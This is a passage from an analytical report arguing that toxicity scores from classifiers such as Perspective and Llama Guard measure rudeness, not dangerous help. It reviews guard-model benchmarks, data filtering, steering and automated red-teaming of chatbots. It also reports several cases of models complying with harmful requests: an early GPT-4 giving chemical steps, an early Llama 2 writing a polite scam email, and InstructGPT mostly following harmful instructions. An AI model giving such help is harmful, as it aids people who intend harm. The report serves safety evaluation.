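| Safe (2,392) | 335 | 2,057 |

Perspective's accuracy is (109 + 2,057) / 3,000, or 72%. A program that never flagged anything would reach 80%, because 2,392 of the responses were safe. About three quarters of the responses Perspective flagged were safe. It flagged none of the unsafe responses about physical harm and 1% of those about illegal items. The 72% does not conflict with Meta's results, because it comes almost entirely from safe responses that Perspective did not flag. Vidgen and colleagues call the tool unsuitable for judging these responses.

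The annotators' labels are somewhat closer to measuring uplift than Meta's. In a few cases, a model complied with a request but answered too poorly to help anyone, and the annotators labeled the answer not unsafe. For example, one model answered a question about bombs by saying only that the user should mix some chemicals.

In this test, Llama Guard recognised only 1% of the unsafe responses about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, although self-harm had been its best category for responses in Meta's own test. A developer's results on its own data can therefore be a poor guide to how its tool performs on other data. GPT-4 was the best classifier, with 89% accuracy, working from a short instruction that the researchers had written.

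*AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the chip company Nvidia, misleadingly compares Perspective's 72% with scores of 97% to 100% for Nvidia's own guard models. Nvidia tested these models on the 100 prompts, all of which are unsafe, whereas the 72% comes from 3,000 responses, most of which are safe. When Vidgen and colleagues gave Perspective the prompts alone, it flagged only 34 of the 100, so the comparison makes Perspective look much better than it was. The comparison also can't show whether any of the tools raise false alarms, since a program that flagged every text would score 100% on the unsafe prompts.

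### Low thresholds and real conversations

A classifier can miss an unsafe text in two ways. It may score the text about the same as harmless ones, or it may score it higher than them but still below the threshold. Lowering the threshold helps only in the second case.

Perspective's result on Nvidia's own test set seems to be mostly of the second kind. Ghosh and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.860, where a random ranking would get a little over 0.6, but an F1 score of only 0.24. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. If everything Perspective flagged was unsafe, an F1 of 0.24 would mean that it caught 14% of the unsafe texts.

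The mix of subjects probably explains why Perspective ranked the texts well. Nvidia's policy covers profanity, threats, harassment and hate, and the first two categories come from Perspective's own list. A high AUPRC on such a collection is not evidence that Perspective can rank texts about weapons.

Tests on real chatbot conversations give a similar result. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 messages that people had sent to a public demo of Vicuna, most of them in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages under a scheme designed for offensive language, and counted about 7% as toxic. At Jigsaw's recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective had a precision of 90.9% and a recall of 2.7%. These figures are consistent with Perspective flagging 11 messages in the test half of the data, 10 of them toxic, and missing another 356 toxic messages.

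The dataset also included messages in which users tried to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules. Perspective caught 1.2% of these, which is consistent with one message out of 86.

Lin and colleagues had meanwhile found a good use for very low scores. To save work, they treated any message that Perspective scored below about 0.04 as non-toxic without reading it. In a trial, this missed only 1 of 48 toxic messages, and it spared them 61% of the first batch. So the same classifier that catches under 3% of toxic messages at 0.7 can catch almost all of them at 0.04, if somebody is willing to check the remaining 39% of the traffic by hand. (The shortcut may also flatter Perspective slightly, because any toxic messages it missed this way were left out of the test.)

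This works only because the labels are about offensive language, which Perspective can rank. In Meta's test, a threshold low enough to catch most of the weapons answers would also have flagged a large share of the safe ones.

Lin and colleagues also tested how much the training data matters by training copies of one small network on different collections and running each copy on the Vicuna messages. The copy trained on Jigsaw's comments found 19% of the toxic messages, with a precision of 57%, while the copy trained on other Vicuna messages found 69%, with a precision of 76%. The second copy had an advantage because the same people labelled its training and test messages. Still, the network was the same, so the difference must come from the examples and labels.

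The Vicuna data is realistic, but it provides limited evidence about dangerous assistance because it tests the classifiers on users' requests, not the chatbot's answers. A polite request for help with a crime may not count as toxic under a scheme for labeling offensive language. The people who tried a new chatbot demo in 2023 may also have behaved differently from today's users.

### Toxic answers that Llama Guard passed as safe

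If toxicity and danger are different properties, a guard model should also let some very rude texts through. Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) found what looks like an example in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*. From more than a million real conversations, they picked 2,546 prompts that tended to draw toxic answers from language models. They then ran Llama Guard on 210 answers that scored above 0.9 on at least one Perspective attribute.

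Llama Guard classified 49 of the 210 (23%) as unsafe. When the researchers replaced its usual policy with definitions adapted from Perspective, the number rose to 68 (32%).

The first figure is partly expected, because Llama Guard's usual policy covers hate and sexual content but has no category for ordinary insults or swearing. An answer that calls somebody stupid may therefore break none of its rules. The second figure is harder to explain, because the adapted definitions should have made Llama Guard detect the same kinds of content as Perspective.

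Luong and colleagues had expected the two tools to agree closely. They reviewed the answers by hand, found Llama Guard's classifications questionable, and asked its developers whether the setup was correct. They published no human labels for the 210 answers, so the result can't show how many were rude but harmless and how many were harmful but missed by Llama Guard. The result is better evidence that guard models don't always follow a new policy supplied by a user. A developer who replaced Perspective with Llama Guard might catch far more weapons answers but far fewer insults.

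In the same study, 630 of the 2,546 prompts scored no higher than 0.3 on any Perspective attribute. Yet 129 of the answers to these prompts from Llama 2, the safest model family in the study, scored above 0.3. Filtering requests by score therefore does not reliably prevent even rude answers.

### Newer models and classifiers

All these comparisons are now at least two years old, and some of the tools they tested were superseded long ago. Researchers have kept using Perspective since then. The safety test suite *aiXamine* (2025), for example, has a language model continue the toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and uses Perspective to score the continuations. This tests for incivility and does not compare Perspective with other classifiers on dangerous material.

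It is therefore unclear whether the gap between Perspective and current guard models is still as large. The gap may well have widened, since guard models have had more room to improve on weapons and drugs than Perspective, which has no category for either. Anyone who wants to check has to run Perspective before it closes at the end of 2026.

A new comparison would also need to report recall for each kind of danger, because overall accuracy becomes less informative as chatbots give fewer unsafe responses. In the test by Vidgen and colleagues, the four commercial models gave unsafe responses 2% of the time. A classifier that never flags anything would be 98% accurate on responses like these.

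## How training can lower toxicity without reducing dangerous help

People who compare two chatbot answers usually prefer the one that is polite, correct and complete. Training a model on their choices therefore pushes it toward both politeness and competence. Politeness lowers its toxicity score, while competence makes its answers more useful, including to people who want to cause harm, unless the developer also trains it to refuse harmful requests.

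Experiments support some parts of this account, while others are inferences.

### What preference training rewards

As a simplified example, suppose that the reward model, which predicts people's preferences during training, gives an answer to a dangerous request a reward of

*R* = *c* × courtesy + *h* × help + *s* × refusal,

where courtesy, help and refusal are each 1 if the answer has that property and 0 if it doesn't. The weights *c*, *h* and *s* reflect what people preferred.

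A rude but correct explanation of how to make a poison earns *h*. A polite version earns *c* + *h*, so training favours it whenever people value courtesy at all. A polite refusal earns *c* + *s*, which beats the polite explanation only if *s* is greater than *h*. Both polite answers include the courtesy weight *c*, so increasing it gives refusal no advantage over the polite explanation.

Real reward models are neural networks and don't add up three numbers. People may also dislike a poison recipe without being told to, and ordinary preference data would then teach some refusal. The problem is worst when the data contain few dangerous requests, or when the developer asks people to reward only helpfulness.

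There is good evidence that further training lowers toxicity. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compares four models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma families before and after the companies trained them to follow instructions. After the training, a smaller share of each model's output scored above 0.5 for toxicity. But the companies had also worked specifically on reducing toxicity, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the fall came from a general preference for courteous answers.

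Evidence also suggests that learning to be helpful doesn't teach a model to refuse. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that several popular instruction-following models were highly unsafe. Adding a few hundred safety demonstrations, about 3% of the training examples, made a Llama model substantially safer without making it significantly less capable. Adding too many made models refuse harmless requests that looked like dangerous ones. These models learned from demonstrations, so the result applies only indirectly to training on preferences.

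The two findings come from different models and tests, so we can only infer from them that the same training can make a model more polite while leaving it just as likely to help a poisoner. It is also an inference, though a plausible one, that training makes the model's harmful answers more useful, because a model that once continued a question with more questions now tries to answer it.

### Removing abusive training text

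Developers can also use toxicity scores before preference training begins, to choose the text a model learns from. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), the paper that introduced the test of the same name, describes an early example in which researchers further trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on web documents with low toxicity.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested this approach more fully at DeepMind. Their standard model had 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and learned from C4, a large collection of web pages. They tried three interventions, separately and together:

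1. They removed every training document that Perspective scored above a limit, then trained a new model on the rest. Limits of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
2. They filtered the output. The model wrote up to four continuations of a text, and the researchers kept the first one that a separate toxicity classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.
3. They steered the model while it wrote, shifting its internal activity toward text that a small classifier predicted would be non-toxic.

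Each model continued a text opening 25 times. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective.

| Model | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Training text filtered at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Output filtered | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Steered | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

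Welbl and colleagues did not test the models for dangerous knowledge, and they warned that toxicity is only one aspect of the harm a language model can do. They did measure loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With the filter's limit at 0.2, loss rose by 21% on the most toxic web pages but by only 2% on Wikipedia articles. A chemistry manual reads much more like Wikipedia than like abuse, so the filtered model probably learned almost as much from manuals and scientific papers as the standard one did.

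The strictest filter removed 78% of the documents, presumably including many manuals. The model trained on the rest predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data, and its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. It would probably also have been worse at explaining how to make a poison, but only because it was worse at most tasks, which a developer selling a chatbot would want to avoid.

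### Human ratings and lost coverage

Human raters confirmed the improvement in tone. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per model, and the average human toxicity rating fell roughly in step with Perspective's score.

Once the researchers had applied strong interventions, the raters found that most of the continuations Perspective still scored above 0.75 were not toxic. In Welbl and colleagues' summary for DeepMind's website, the human ratings of these texts fall to nearly zero while Perspective's average stays around 0.85. Texts that mention certain identities were especially common among the false alarms. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". A developer who kept trying to lower the score at that point would mostly have been removing harmless text.

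Filtering the training text also made the models worse at predicting text by and about marginalised groups. The standard model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering raised the loss, or prediction error, more for sentences about women. The standard model predicted text about Hispanic Americans better than text about European Americans, yet filtering hurt predictions about Hispanic Americans most. Loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern when it tested detoxified models on harmless tweets in African-American English and on tweets that mention minorities.

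When used as a safety measure, a toxicity filter mistakenly removes harmless text about minorities and keeps dangerous text such as a manual for making poison.

### Steering

Steering changes how a model writes without changing its training text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method that finds a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic from non-toxic text, then shifts the activity away from the toxic side.

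The side effects depend on how much the toxicity direction overlaps with others. Let *v* be the toxicity direction and *u* the direction for some other property, each of length 1. A shift of size *a* along *v* changes the position along *u* by *a*(*v* · *u*). If the two directions are at right angles, *v* · *u* is zero and the other property doesn't change.

Li and colleagues wanted a model's internal representation of toxicity to overlap little with its other representations, so that they could reduce toxicity without damaging general ability. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on the same amount of clean web text and added between 0% and 25% of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the unsteered models more toxic, but it also gave them a clearer internal distinction between toxic and non-toxic text. After steering, models trained with some 4chan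 text were less toxic than models trained on clean text alone, though adding more 4chan text helped only up to a point.

These experiments measured toxicity and general ability, not knowledge of weapons, and knowledge may not correspond to a single direction. But steering methods are meant to reduce toxicity and leave everything else intact, including the model's knowledge of chemistry, so if they improve, they will probably preserve dangerous knowledge better too.

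### Automated searches for offensive answers

Developers also use classifiers of offensive language to find failures before release. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write test questions for a DeepMind chatbot and a classifier score the answers. They trained their own classifier because Perspective and other classifiers that ignored the earlier conversation had done poorly. Of the answers to half a million questions, the classifier flagged 18,444 (3.7%) as offensive. The researchers then trained the question-writing model to provoke such answers, and one version succeeded more than 40% of the time.

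That training gave each question a reward of −log(1 − *r*), where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the answer is offensive. The reward is 4.6 when *r* is 0.99 and 0.01 when *r* is 0.01. A courteous explanation of how to make a poison would probably have a low *r*, so the question-writing model would get almost no reward for eliciting one. The questions were also ordinary conversation openers, which rarely invite dangerous help.

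The search's findings included insults, discriminatory jokes and sexual remarks. On DeepMind's website, Perez and colleagues listed ways to fix such failures, such as blocking common phrases, removing the training text that the model had quoted and training the model to make the bad answer less likely. A developer could repeat the search and fixes many times, and make the chatbot much less offensive, without ever seeing a polite but dangerous answer.

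Perez and colleagues acknowledged that a flawed classifier can miss whole kinds of failure, but their method works with any detector. Using other detectors, they found that the chatbot gave out real phone numbers as its own and repeated private text from its training data. A developer with a good classifier for weapons advice could use the method to search for such advice.

### Filters for dangerous knowledge

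Developers can also filter training text by subject instead of tone. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce models that know little about biology relevant to weapons. Their filter has two stages:

1. It checks each document against a list of technical terms, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 92% of the training documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking.
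2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, examines the rest and removes those that score above a threshold.

Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power that training the model required.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on filtered and unfiltered text. For the main phase of training, they removed every document the term list caught, 8.42% of the total, without using the classifier. For one of the filtered models, they used the classifier in a shorter final phase, which let some useful science back into the training text.

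O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance on that version. They did somewhat better on the multiple-choice version, though still worse than the unfiltered model. The researchers saw no overall loss of ability outside biology.

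The filtered models still did poorly on the missing subjects after further training on some 300 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of text about them. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had withstood less than a tenth as much of this further training.

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models trained on equal numbers of documents, one on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and the results for mathematics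 were noisy.

This is a modest effect on a model that knew little to begin with. The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a filter. The classifier that did best in preliminary tests was a version of Claude with written instructions, but when the researchers added it as a second stage, the filter slightly increased dangerous knowledge. They suspect the preliminary tests, which used documents written by a language model, were too unlike real training text.

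Both teams tested what a model can recall and did not measure uplift. O'Brien and colleagues tested only fairly weak models that had not been trained as chatbots. Their filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it with the question, as a search tool might. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model gives limited uplift in that case, because its user could run the same search. That seems right for a single fact, but less so for a task that requires combining many facts.

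Chen and colleagues have not tested how well their filter survives further training, and they leave open how much harmful knowledge a developer can remove without losing useful science. It is also hard to know how widely companies filter this way. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered a downloadable model's training data, especially to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune that the big companies could afford such filtering but reveal very little about what they do.

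### Knowledge and propensity

The success of these filters is puzzling given the results of filtering out toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies, including the one by Li and colleagues, in which models trained on text without toxic or harmful material were sometimes easier to prompt into producing harmful output, even after safety training.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works on knowledge but not on propensities. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model that never trained on them can't easily work it out. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, takes no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency from many kinds of text. It may even need some bad examples to learn what to avoid. They present this as speculation, and nobody has yet tested it directly by filtering for knowledge and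 for propensities in otherwise identical models.

If they are right, a model trained on no dangerous biology might still try to help a poisoner but would get the details wrong. It could also be just as rude, because removing virology papers from its training data would remove few insults. Toxicity filtering would make the model's tone milder but leave its knowledge of virology intact.

### One classifier as filter and judge

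Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter their training text and to score the models' toxicity. They chose it as the filter because it matched the automatic test most closely. To avoid this overlap when filtering the models' output, they used a separate classifier, but it was trained on Civil Comments, a dataset released by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that much of the field is circular in this way. Researchers used Perspective's scores to train other classifiers and steering methods, then judged the results by those same scores or by benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. A system that copies Perspective's mistakes does well on such a test because the answer key contains the same mistakes.

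Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, so using it to filter training text removes harmless text in that dialect. The model becomes worse at writing the dialect, which leaves less of it for Perspective to flag when it scores the model's output. The toxicity score improves without showing that the model has become worse at the dialect.

A filter that removes text with high Perspective toxicity scores keeps a polite guide to fraud in the training data, because the guide scores low. The model learns from the guide, and when it later writes a polite scam email, that email also scores low.

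Hartmann and colleagues base their argument on a literature search and qualitative evidence, and haven't measured how much this circularity changed any model. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters also judged the filtered models less toxic, which suggests that circularity doesn't explain all of the improvement. But those raters were judging toxicity, so they couldn't have detected a change in dangerous help either.

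### Separating courtesy from refusal

A low toxicity score doesn't distinguish a model trained to refuse dangerous requests from one trained to be pleasant and never to refuse. Defenders of toxicity scores can reply that this matters little in practice, because companies usually reduce toxicity and train refusal together, so a chatbot with a low score has probably also learned to refuse someone who wants help poisoning a person. That is a reasonable guess about a careful company's product, but a poor one when the developer wanted a model that never refuses.

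Someone could separate the effects by training four copies of the same model. The table shows what the account in this section predicts.

| Extra training | Toxicity on ordinary requests | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| None | high | some |
| Courtesy only | low | at least as many |
| Refusal only | little changed | few |
| Both | low | few |

If the copy trained only to be courteous also fulfilled far fewer dangerous requests, this explanation would be wrong, and a falling toxicity score would be better evidence of safety than it now seems. The researchers should measure toxicity on ordinary requests. Refusals are usually polite, so a copy that refused more often would have a lower toxicity score on dangerous requests.

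Evaluators would also need to judge help separately from tone. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusal, does this by counting an answer as fulfilling a request if it contains substantial content that directly assists with it, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning, and counting a cheerful answer without such content as a refusal. This rule doesn't cover whether the content is correct, so experts would still have to grade how useful the answers that fulfill requests are.

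Testing reward models is an easier way to answer part of the question, because they determine what preference training encourages. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model pairs of answers, each made up of a refusal and a harmful response, and checks which gets the higher reward. It has 100 pairs for dangerous requests and another 100 for offensive ones. A reward model that preferred refusal on the offensive requests but not on the dangerous ones would tend to produce a chatbot that is polite but helps with dangerous requests, such as how to poison someone.

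Even this test may not separate tone from danger. The harmful responses come from a model without the usual safety training, and some may be rude as well as dangerous. A reward model could give those responses low scores for their rudeness alone. To rule that out, researchers could rewrite each dangerous response to be as courteous as the refusal and check whether the reward model still scores the refusal higher.

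## How falling toxicity scores were read as growing safety

Between 2020 and 2023, developers and researchers repeatedly reported that newer language models produced less toxic text than older ones. Some readers concluded that the models were becoming safer. With its premises written out, the inference is:

1. The new model scores lower on a toxicity benchmark than the old one.
2. The benchmark represents the harms that matter.
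3. Other harms did not grow.
4. So the new model is safer.

Anyone who accepts that a model's toxicity score fell needs only one of two other premises to conclude that the model became safer. The first is that the benchmark covers every harm that matters. The second is that the model hasn't become more dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. Given the second premise, a lower score is an improvement even if the benchmark measures only rudeness.

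Developers seldom argued in print that a lower toxicity score meant a safer model. They mostly reported the lower score, and often admitted in the same document that the benchmark was narrow or that other dangers had grown.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Many of the scores came from the test that *RealToxicityPrompts* introduced in 2020. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI took sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used Perspective to score their toxicity from 0 to 1. Because toxic sentences are rare, they picked 25,000 from each quarter of that range. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt, about 12 tokens long on average. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts themselves scored at least 0.5, which counts as toxic.

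The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. Perspective scores every continuation, and the researchers calculate two numbers:

- the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts;
- the toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more.

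If the highest scores for three prompts are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.57 and the toxicity probability is two thirds.

The table gives some of the results. CTRL-Wiki is an early model called CTRL, set to write in the manner of Wikipedia.

| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
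|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL-Wiki | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

Both measures depend on the worst of 25 continuations, so they can be high even when toxic continuations are uncommon. If each continuation had the same independent chance *q* of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation would be 1 − (1 − *q*)^25. GPT-3's figure of 0.50 for non-toxic prompts would then correspond to a *q* of about 2.7%.

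The test suited the models of its time. They had been through only the first stage of training, so they continued text and were bad at following instructions. Their visible failure was producing abuse that nobody had asked for. Even without a prompt, all five models in the study produced text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts. The test was designed with products such as autocomplete in mind, where a model finishes a customer's half-written sentence. It imitated that use well because its prompts were half-written sentences too.

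"RealToxicityPrompts" claimed that toxic output hinders the safe deployment of language models. This implies that a model that produces abuse isn't ready for release, but not that every model that avoids it is ready. The paper mentioned misuse separately, when it called for better policy on releasing large models to the public.

### Whether toxicity fell

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early and influential report of lower toxicity in an aligned model. It presented OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained on human preferences. The abstract mentions "reductions in toxic output generation" but not the conditions under which they occurred. The results in the body of the paper depend heavily on the instruction that the researchers put before each prompt.

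| Instruction | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Be safe and respectful | about 25% fewer toxic outputs |
| None | no clear difference |
| Be toxic | much more toxic |

Human raters confirmed the first two results. The most likely explanation for all three is that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, whether to be respectful or abusive. Ouyang and colleagues called the improvement in toxicity small. Their least toxic model, trained only on demonstrations, produced the continuations that raters liked least. They suspected that it wrote very short or degenerate text, which can also score low on toxicity.

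OpenAI reported a much larger fall a year later. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on RealToxicityPrompts, about a ninth of GPT-3.5's rate of 6.48%.

OpenAI gave these figures as a share of generations, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.50 for GPT-3, which is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. If each continuation had an independent 0.73% chance of being toxic, about 17% of prompts would have at least one toxic continuation in 25. At 6.48%, about 81% would, so the improvement by that measure would be about fivefold instead of ninefold. GPT-4 was far less toxic than GPT-3.5 on either measure.

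Meta tested its Llama 2 models with ToxiGen instead, which measures how often a model produces toxic or hateful text about groups of people, as judged by a classifier. In *Llama 2* (2023), the largest model's rate drops from 24.60% before further training to 0.01% in the chat version. That is so low that the test can hardly distinguish this model from a better one.

A drop like this is fairly reliable when a developer tests both models at the same time with the same classifier. Comparisons with older published figures are less reliable because Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues report that when Pozzobon and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version of Perspective, they found 49% fewer toxic prompts and got a different order for the 37 models in HELM's toxicity test. A developer could therefore move up or down the ranking without changing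 its model.

Suppose a 2020 paper reports that 10% of a model's outputs are toxic, but a retrained classifier would flag only 5% of the same outputs. If a new model scores 6% on the retrained classifier, it looks much better than the old model's published 10%, although it is slightly worse than the old model.

Published toxicity results for GPT-3 can differ widely. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports a toxicity probability of 87% for toxic prompts and 50% for non-toxic ones. *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's models, used the same threshold and number of continuations for the largest GPT-3 model and found 100% and 31%. A classifier that had become more lenient wouldn't explain both changes, because the figure for toxic prompts rose while the figure for non-toxic prompts fell. A different selection of prompts may account for some of the difference.

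### Harms that toxicity tests leave out

The second premise, that the benchmark represents the harms that matter, gets little support from the people who ran the tests. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but they stopped because the raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would use it. They replaced that question with narrower ones, which they called proxies, such as whether an answer insults a protected group or is unsuitable for a customer assistant. They also added public tests, including RealToxicityPrompts.

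The researchers first tried to measure something closer to dangerous assistance but gave up because it depends on the user. They never argued that toxicity scores measured the same thing.

Raters also recorded whether an answer gave harmful advice. But most labels of this kind came up too rarely in customers' ordinary requests to reveal a difference between models. Such a sample can't show that the models avoid giving harmful advice, since very few customers may have asked for any.

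*Llama 2* gives an example of an improvement that a toxicity score would probably miss. Meta asked two versions of its chat model for a scam email requesting $10,000. The early version, from before the later safety training, wrote a courteous appeal from a traveller who had been robbed and promised to pay the money back. The later version refused and explained why scams are wrong. Both answers are polite, so a toxicity classifier would presumably give both a low score, although only the first helps a scammer.

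Besides using ToxiGen, Meta's researchers wrote requests to provoke unsafe answers about crime, hateful behaviour and unqualified advice, such as medical or financial advice. Human raters scored the answers on a five-point scale, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. They found some violations from the chat models, even though those models' ToxiGen rates were practically zero. The results don't conflict, because the human evaluation used different requests and a much wider standard than ToxiGen.

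Meta's tests of 12 models before any further training give another reason to doubt that lower toxicity means greater safety. The least toxic was Falcon 7B, a small model from another developer, with a ToxiGen rate of 14.53%. It also had the lowest share of answers that were both truthful and informative on a separate test, at 25.95%. The largest Llama 2 model had a higher toxicity rate, 24.60%, but also the highest share of truthful and informative answers, 50.18%.

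Meta speculated that its models did no better on toxicity because it had chosen not to filter the training text aggressively. It also observed that models trained on less filtered text needed fewer examples to learn to behave safely, though it gave no figures for this in its discussion of the results. If the observation is right, a developer who builds on the least toxic model might be choosing one that is harder to make safe.

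A toxicity rate also ignores severity, because it counts each text above the threshold once, whether it is a mild insult or a call to violence. Other safety tests often ignore severity too. Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed distinguish between levels of severity, and that only 14 of those justify the levels they use. About four fifths of the 210 test only for kinds of harm that their makers defined in advance, so a developer can do well on many such tests without learning anything about a danger that none of them includes.

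### Dangers that grew

A narrow improvement such as lower toxicity can be offset if other risks grow, and OpenAI's account of GPT-4 gives good reason to think some did. OpenAI wrote that the model's additional capabilities "lead to new risk surfaces", and had more than 50 outside experts test it in areas such as cybersecurity and biological risk.

When asked how to make a dangerous chemical at home, an early version of GPT-4 gave steps and a chemical scheme, which OpenAI removed from its published report. The version released in March 2023 declined. OpenAI attributes the improvement in such refusals partly to extra training data it collected on dangerous chemicals. The example shows that the model could give this kind of help until OpenAI trained it to refuse. It doesn't prove that one version was both polite and dangerous, because OpenAI didn't publish a separate toxicity rate for the early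 version.

OpenAI also had specialists compare GPT-4 with search engines on questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The specialists finished their research sooner with GPT-4, sometimes by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI thought the information would be most useful to people with no formal scientific training. The test resembles a measurement of uplift because it compares the model with what people already have, but it measured research time rather than success, and the testers chose the questions themselves.

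The testers also found that GPT-4's answers were often too vague or impractical to use, and that longer answers were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI concluded that access to the model alone was not enough to make such a weapon. The comparison was with search engines, so it can't show how much more dangerous GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5. OpenAI did expect GPT-4 to be better than GPT-3 at producing misleading political content and similar material, and therefore more open to abuse.

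The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives stronger evidence of safety in the same paragraph as the toxicity rates. GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. Unlike the toxicity rate, this figure bears directly on dangerous assistance, but the effect on uplift also depends on how useful the remaining answers are. If GPT-3.5 answered 100 requests from a large set of prohibited ones, GPT-4 would answer 18 from the same set. GPT-4 would give as much help in total if each of its answers were about 5.6 times as useful (100/18), and more help if the ratio were higher. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio, and for many requests it may be close to 1.

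InstructGPT's developers had not yet tried to stop it from answering harmful requests. They told the raters who supplied the training data to put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful, and reversed this priority only for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that perhaps their models' greatest limitation was that they mostly follow instructions even when this could cause real-world harm. They also warned that a model that better follows its user's intentions is easier to misuse.

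Raters preferred answers from the biggest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, a large gain in usefulness. The full paper showed that the new model was much better at doing what people asked, that it would usually do so even if they asked for something harmful, and that it was somewhat less toxic if they asked it to be respectful. These findings don't show that the model was safer overall, and the researchers didn't say that it was. They described their models as neither fully aligned nor fully safe.

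### What readers concluded

Some later researchers drew broader conclusions from low toxicity. *DecodingTrust* noted that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced little toxic text and sometimes refused toxic prompts, and on that basis credited OpenAI with considerable efforts to promote responsible development and use. OpenAI had made such efforts, but the refused prompts contained offensive language, so neither the refusals nor the low scores are evidence of how the models responded to a polite request for help with a crime.

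Other readers drew conclusions closer to what the scores can support. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024) repeats Meta's result for the Llama 2 chat models as 0% toxic generations. It treats the figure as evidence about Meta's work on toxicity and bias, which ToxiGen was meant to test, and then looks for harms that the figure might hide.

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used Perspective to score models' answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Downloadable models had about the same average toxicity as proprietary ones. The scores support the paper's conclusion that downloadable models can control toxicity equally well, but not its further claim that this makes them viable for applications focused on trustworthiness.

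Toxicity scores are especially unsuitable for judging responses to jailbreak prompts, because many of these prompts ask for dangerous help, and a polite answer that provides it can score the same as a polite refusal.

### Reasons for reporting toxicity

The developers had good reasons to publish toxicity scores. Perspective was free and fast, so other researchers could repeat a test on a new model within days. Human ratings of the same material would have cost far more and varied somewhat between groups of raters.

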